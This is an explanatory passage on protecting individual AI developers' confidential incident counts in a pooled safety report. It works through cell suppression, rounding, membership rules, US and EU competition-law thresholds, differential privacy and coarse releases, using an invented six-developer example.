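The organisers in Boston and at MIT focused on hiding each company's inputs. A pool of AI developers would also need rules about what to publish. Statistical offices have used such rules for decades, but usually with far more contributors.

The simplest rule, a minimum number of contributors, blocks totals that cover only one or two developers while withholding little information from readers. It doesn't protect a developer whose figure makes up most of a total, or stop someone from subtracting two permitted totals that differ by one company to find that company's figure.

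### Withholding cells of a table

Suppose the publisher divides the first quarter's 56 incidents by type and by product.

| Type | Chatbots | Coding agents | Other products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| Data leaks | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Unauthorised actions | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 22 | 9 | 56 |

All seven unauthorised actions by coding agents happened at A, so the publisher withholds that cell. This is called *suppression*. On its own it does not hide the figure, because a reader can subtract the row's other cells from its total (11 − 2 − 2 = 7).

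The publisher has to withhold a second cell in the row, such as the 2 for other products. But readers could still calculate the 7 from the coding agents column (22 − 9 − 6), so the publisher has to withhold the 6 too. Readers could then recover the 6 from its own row (17 − 8 − 3) and use it to find the 7, so the publisher also withholds the 3. Withholding extra cells to protect the risky one is called *complementary suppression*.

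| Type | Chatbots | Coding agents | Other products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| Data leaks | 8 | withheld | withheld | 17 |
| Unauthorised actions | 2 | withheld | withheld | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 22 | 9 | 56 |

Readers can still narrow down the missing numbers. If the risky cell is x, the cell to its right must be 9 − x, the cell above it 13 − x, and the remaining cell x − 4. None of these can be negative, so x is between 4 and 9.

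Hundepool and colleagues extend the p% rule to judge whether such a range is wide enough. For a cell with one contributor, the top of the range must exceed the true figure by at least p per cent. If the true figure is 7 incidents and p is 10, the top must be at least 7.7, so a range that ends at 9 passes easily. For counts this small, a publisher would want to set the minimum width in incidents rather than as a percentage.

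The publisher could have withheld the chatbot cells in those two rows instead of the cells for other products. This would hide 23 incidents in the four missing cells instead of 18. But x could then be anything from 0 to 9, so no one could prove that A had at least four incidents.

These ranges apply to outsiders. Suppose both of the unauthorised actions under "other products" happened at B. B knows from the published table that the two withheld cells in that row add up to 9, so it can subtract its own 2 and find A's 7. Hundepool and colleagues warn about rows like this, where each of the two withheld cells has a single contributor. The remedy is to choose a complementary cell with several contributors.

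In a pool of six developers, few cells contain incidents from three or more. Developers C, D and E had only four incidents between them, and F had none, so at least five of the nine cells contain incidents only from A and B. In each of those cells, B can find A's exact count. If the publisher required incidents from at least three developers in every cell, it would have to withhold at least five cells before any complementary suppression. It would do better to drop the breakdown by product and publish only the three row totals, provided each meets the three-developer minimum.

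Hundepool and colleagues describe two alternatives to blank cells. One is to print the cell's possible range, such as "4 to 9", so readers don't have to calculate it. They say nobody has put this into practice, because it tends to affect more cells and most users seem to prefer actual figures. The other is *controlled tabular adjustment*, in which the publisher changes the risky cell and then alters other cells as little as possible to keep the totals right. For example, it could print 5 instead of 7, and change the 2 beside it to 4, the 6 above it to 8 and the remaining 3 to 1. Every row and column would still add up, but the table would report one data leak in other products when there were three. That may be tolerable in a table of farm incomes, but someone might act on the wrong number in a safety report.

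### Rounding and broader categories

If the publisher rounds 56 to the nearest ten and prints 60, readers know only that the total is between 55 and 64. B's upper estimate for A rises from 44 to 52, which is 30 per cent too high instead of 10. Rounding changes the total by at most 5, so readers lose little accuracy.

Rounding also makes subtraction less precise. If the second-quarter totals were rounded to the nearest ten, 59 for the original six developers and 68 for all seven would become 60 and 70. Readers could then work out only that G had between 1 and 19 incidents, rather than exactly 9, but they would still know it had at least one.

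Rounding may fail to protect contributors unless the publisher rounds every figure. Suppose it rounds the counts for two types of incident to the nearest five and prints 5 for each. Each count could be anything from 3 to 7, but if the publisher also prints their exact total of 14, both must be 7. Frequent updates can also reveal the exact figure behind a rounded one. When a daily counter rounded to the nearest ten changes from 60 to 70, anyone watching can tell that the total has just reached 65, unless several incidents arrived at once. Rounding to the nearest ten is also useless for small cells, since the table's 2, 3 and 4 would all become 0.

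Merging categories hides small cells without leaving blanks. If the publisher combined coding agents with other products, the table would show nine unauthorised actions in the merged column, and an outsider could only tell that A had at most nine. B could still subtract its own 2 and get 7. Merging would also hide the fact that coding agents cause most of the unauthorised actions, which may be the most useful finding in the table.

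Merging has one advantage over suppression if the publisher chooses the categories before the figures come in. A blank cell suggests that one or two developers dominate that cell or a nearby one, but a broad category chosen in advance gives no such hint.

### Delay and rules about membership

Delaying publication makes a disclosed figure less useful to competitors but no harder to calculate. If the publisher waits a year to release the totals of 54 and 14, the difference is still A's 40. That figure would be just as useful to a lawyer suing over something that happened in that quarter.

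A shorter delay, lasting only until every developer has submitted and checked its figures, is also worthwhile because the publisher can then release one final total, with no provisional total for readers to subtract from it. The delay would be a bigger problem if developers relied on the statistic for urgent warnings, but members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a separate channel for those.

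Fixing the roster for a year removes most opportunities for subtraction during that year. G would have to wait until January to join, and the publisher would never release two totals for the same quarter that cover different members. In January, readers would be unable to compare the old members' incidents with the same members' incidents a year earlier, which is the comparison they would most want.

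Admitting newcomers in groups can preserve that comparison. Suppose G, H and I join together and have 9, 4 and 3 incidents. The publisher can release one total with the newcomers and one without, because the difference of 16 covers three companies. H can make the closest estimate of another newcomer's figure by subtracting its own 4 from 16, which gives 12 for G, or 33 per cent too high. But if the three had 9, 1 and 0 incidents, the difference would be 10, and H could subtract its own 1 to get exactly 9. The publisher therefore has to apply its dominance test to the newcomers as a separate pool. It might also wait a long time for three newcomers, because few companies develop frontier models.

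The publisher can't make developers leave in groups. If B left, the safest course would be to end the old series, start a new one for the remaining members and never restate an earlier quarter's totals without B's figures.

### Checking each release against the earlier ones

None of these rules is reliable unless someone checks each new release against the earlier ones. The publisher can keep a ledger of every figure it has released, with the quarter, roster and definition behind each. Before a new release, it adds the proposed figures and any counts developers have published themselves to the ledger, then works out the highest and lowest value each contribution could take.

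It should do this for several possible attackers. For each of the six developers, the attacker might be an outsider, any one of the five rivals, or any of the ten pairs of rivals. That makes 16 attackers per developer and 96 ranges in all, which an ordinary computer can calculate in moments.

In the second quarter, for example, the publisher has already announced a total of 68 and wants to add a figure for the original six. The check would show that publishing the exact figure of 59 would reveal G's count to be 9. If the figure were rounded to 60, the original six could have had between 55 and 64, so G could have had between 4 and 13. The publisher could then decide whether that range is wide enough or whether to publish nothing about the original six.

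Refusing to publish a total can itself reveal information about the counts. Suppose the publisher is known to withhold any total that places a contribution within a range narrower than five incidents. A total for D, E and F places each of them between zero and the total, so if the publisher withholds it, readers can infer that the three had at most four incidents together. The query-matrix test avoids this problem because it depends only on the rosters. For checks that depend on the counts, the publisher has to keep the exact rule secret.

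Slavković and Seeman regard this secrecy as a weakness of traditional disclosure control in general, because outsiders can't judge how well the rules work or correct for what they leave out.

### Thresholds in competition law

Lawyers for a pool might reach for a different test. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once promised not to challenge certain surveys among competing healthcare providers, except in extraordinary circumstances. The DOJ and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* set these conditions for surveys of prices and wages:

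1. A third party, such as a trade association or university, runs the survey.
2. The data are more than three months old.
3. At least five providers contribute to each published statistic, none accounts for more than 25 per cent of it, and nobody can identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

The invented pool has enough contributors, and it could meet the age condition by waiting until July to publish figures for January to March. But it fails because A supplies 71.4 per cent of the total, and the limit is a quarter. For A's 40 incidents to fall within that limit, the total would have to be at least 160, so other developers would have to report another 104 incidents.

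Passing would not have given the pool legal protection, because the statement, from the DOJ and FTC's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), covered only healthcare and the agencies have withdrawn it. Lawyers had widely used it as a guide in other industries, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements That Defined Limited Safe Harbor for Information Sharing*. The DOJ withdrew it in February 2023. The DOJ's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* called the healthcare statements "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. The FTC voted 3–0 to withdraw it that July, and both agencies now judge each case separately.

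In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left a notable gap, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They began work on a replacement in February 2026. The DOJ's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* asked, among other things, whether businesses need guidance on sharing information and data. The agencies later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, and Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that some early commenters asked for new safe harbours. In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

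The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) took effect on 21 July 2023. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) reports that the Commission rewrote the chapter on exchanging information. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the final aggregated information. That keeps B from seeing A's submission, but B can still subtract its own figure, 12, from the total, 56, to estimate A's figure at 44.

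This follows from competition law's concern with collusion. The US agencies said their conditions were meant to keep rivals from using a survey to discuss or coordinate prices and costs. Requiring old data serves that purpose because last year's prices are a poor basis for fixing next year's, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to keep an old incident count from being used in court.

The 25 per cent limit protects a single total well. If no contributor supplies more than a quarter of the total, a rival that subtracts its own figure still has at least three-quarters left, which is at least three times any other contribution. But suppose seven developers had ten incidents each, and a publisher released a total of 70 for all seven and a total of 60 for the first six. Both totals would meet the numerical limits, but subtracting one from the other would give the seventh developer's exact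 figure. A careful publisher might catch this under the broader condition that nobody can identify a provider's figures, but only if it checked the two totals together.

It is unclear whether pooled incident counts would raise much antitrust concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026), Miller argued that frontier AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a special waiver suggests. That November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of experts about a harder case, that of agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several pointed to DOJ business review letters, in which the department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. A pool could request a letter before collecting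 any figures, but a favourable one would only address antitrust, not whether B can work out A's count.

### Adding random noise

All the rules so far depend on guessing what attackers know. *Differential privacy* doesn't. It limits how much one contribution can affect the published result, whatever else the attacker has. McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues (2022), in *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting*, define a version for phone users. For a pool of companies, the standard definition compares two sets of figures that differ only in one developer's contribution. For any set of possible published results, the probability of a result in that set must satisfy:

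probability with one set of figures ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

Here e is about 2.72, and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. If ε is 0, the result doesn't depend on the figures. If ε is 1, changing one developer's figure can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

The guarantee has to cover a developer's whole contribution. A weaker guarantee that hid only the presence of a single incident would need very little noise, but it would conceal only whether developer A had 40 incidents or 41, which A doesn't much care about.

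The publisher first caps each contribution, say at 50, so that a developer with 90 incidents counts as 50. One developer can then change the total by at most 50. Next, the publisher draws a random number from a *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, and adds it to the total. The probability density of a noise value z is:

e^(−|z| / b) / 2b

The scale b sets how spread out the noise is, and the publisher uses:

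b = cap / ε

Suppose one developer's figure changes and shifts the total by 50. To produce the same published result, the noise z must change by 50 in the opposite direction. The noise density then changes by a factor of at most e^(50/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

With a cap of 50 and ε of 1, b is 50, and the published total would be too noisy to be useful. The standard deviation of the Laplace noise is √2 × b, or about 71, while the true total is 56. The noise would be larger than the total in about a third of quarters, and the published figure would be negative in about one in six.

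The protection still limits what B can learn about A, even if B knows everyone else's figures. If B initially thinks A is equally likely to have had 0 or 40 incidents, B can be at most 69 per cent sure of either answer after seeing any published result. The same limit holds if all five rivals work together.

The publisher can reduce the noise by lowering the cap, but it then measures something else.

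| Cap | Sum after capping | Standard deviation of noise | Noise as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 70.7 | 126% |
| 10 | 24 | 14.1 | 59% |
| 5 | 14 | 7.1 | 51% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 28% |

With a cap of 10, A and B each count as 10, so the sum misses most of the incidents. With a cap of 1, the sum becomes the number of developers that had any incidents, which was five of the six. That count is sensible to measure, but a typical error of one or two still matters in a pool of six. The publisher must also choose the cap without looking at the figures, because a cap set just above the largest contribution would reveal it.

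A higher ε also reduces the noise. With a cap of 50 and ε of 10, the standard deviation falls to about 7, which readers might accept. The formal limit is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a reader might become almost certain that A had 40 incidents rather than zero. The noise would still hide smaller differences, such as whether A had 40 or 35. That may be enough for a developer that doesn't mind people knowing roughly how many incidents it had, but few such developers would need a confidential pool.

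Differential privacy needs more contributors to produce a useful total, because the noise stays the same size as the pool grows. If developers averaged 9.3 incidents, as in the invented pool, ten developers would have a total of about 93, and noise of 71 would be about three-quarters of that. Bringing the noise down to a tenth of the total would take about 76 developers. With 600, the noise would be just over 1 per cent of the total.

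Frequent releases weaken the protection because the values of ε add up. Four quarterly totals, each released with an ε of 1, protect a developer's yearly record only at an ε of 4. To keep the yearly ε at 1, the publisher would have to use 0.25 each quarter, which raises the standard deviation of each quarter's noise to 283 incidents. The sum of the four quarters would then have a standard deviation of 566. A single yearly release with a cap of 200 incidents per developer would halve that to 283, which is still more than the 224 incidents the pool would record in a year if every quarter matched its first.

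The publisher must also never release the same total again with fresh noise. A reader could average 100 such releases and cut the noise's standard deviation from 71 to about 7.

Despite these drawbacks, differential privacy has an advantage over suppression, because the publisher can announce the cap, ε and the type of noise without weakening the guarantee. Readers then know how large the errors are likely to be. Slavković and Seeman give this openness as one reason to use differential privacy, and note that statistical privacy methods can apply to businesses as well as people.

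### Adding noise without a trusted publisher

With distributed differential privacy, the developers add the noise themselves, inside the secure aggregation protocol. Chen, Özgür and colleagues (2022), in *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation*, show that for the statistics they study, the results can be as accurate as those from a central body trusted with the raw data.

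In the invented pool, each of the six developers could add a small random share of the noise to its count before masking it. Laplace noise can be split so that the six shares together have the same distribution as a single draw, with a standard deviation of 71. The masks work only on whole numbers, so in practice the developers would use a whole-number version of the noise. If each developer instead added enough noise to protect itself without relying on the others, the standard deviation of the total would be 173.

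Having each developer add a share of the noise depends on the other developers' honesty. B knows its own share and can subtract it, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 65. If all five of A's rivals subtracted theirs, only A's share would remain, with a standard deviation of about 29. A developer could also skip its share, and nobody could tell from the masked numbers. The pool can allow for this by making each share larger. If the shares were large enough that any four gave the full guarantee, the pool could tolerate two dishonest developers, but the standard deviation of the noise in the total would rise from 71 to 87.

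McMillan and colleagues, most of them at Apple, rely on the same effect for phones. Each phone adds enough noise for a weak guarantee of its own (ε of 3), and the noise from other phones strengthens that guarantee. With more than 1,000 phones, the total has an ε of at most 1, apart from a one-in-a-million allowance. The system releases nothing if too few phones take part. At that allowance, their formula for this strengthening doesn't apply to groups of fewer than about 230, so it wouldn't help a pool of AI developers.

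One part of the phone design would suit a small pool. Each phone keeps its own record of how much privacy it has used up and stops answering when it reaches a limit. A developer could likewise keep its own count, rather than rely on the publisher's, and refuse to contribute to further totals once it had used up its yearly allowance.

### Publishing less than a total

If exact totals reveal too much and noisy ones are useless, the publisher can release something coarser. How much this helps depends on what B already knows. The last column below uses the same assumption as the earlier example of the prior-posterior rule, that B can tell the four smallest developers had two to six incidents in total.

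| Release | First quarter | B's upper limit for A | B's range for A with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 56 | 44 | 38 to 42 |
| Rounded to ten | 60 | 52 | 37 to 50 |
| Broad range | 50 to 99 | 87 | 32 to 85 |
| More than 50? | Yes | none | 33 or more |

Coarser releases greatly loosen B's upper limit on A's count but barely change the lower limit, because rounding cannot hide that one developer accounts for most of a large total. Even a one-word answer lets B conclude that A had at least 33 incidents, since nobody else could have supplied them.

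A yes-or-no answer works best when the publisher sets one threshold in advance and keeps it. If outsiders could ask about a different threshold each time, they could find any total from 0 to 63 with six answers, since each answer can halve the possibilities. The threshold also needs to be well above zero, because a total of zero exposes every member's count as zero.

The publisher could make a yes-or-no answer differentially private by giving the wrong answer at random, 27 per cent of the time for an ε of 1. This adds far less noise than the total would need, but a regulator is unlikely to accept a safety report that is wrong that often.

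Broad ranges are safe only if the publisher fixes their boundaries beforehand. If it reported "46 to 66" because the true total was 56, a reader who suspected this could recover the total by taking the midpoint. Fixed ranges also protect newcomers well while the total stays in the same range. In the second quarter, 59 and 68 would both appear as "50 to 99", so G could have had anything from 0 to 49 incidents. But the pool's incidents could also nearly double, from 50 to 99, without changing the published range.

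A trend shows whether the problem is growing, which a broad range can hide. For a fixed roster of six, the publisher could announce only that incidents rose in the second quarter. B's own count fell by one, so B would learn that the other five developers' combined count rose by at least two, but not which developers reported more incidents. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about any one company. They also wouldn't know whether the total rose from 56 to 59 or from 1 to 100, so the publisher might want to add a percentage.

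Publishing the percentage change between two totals would let anyone who knew the first total work out the second. Even without knowing either total, a reader who saw a rise of 5.4 per cent could tell that the first was at least 37, because no smaller whole number can rise by 5.4 per cent to another whole number. Publishing only whether the total rose or fell avoids this, as long as the publisher never releases the totals themselves.
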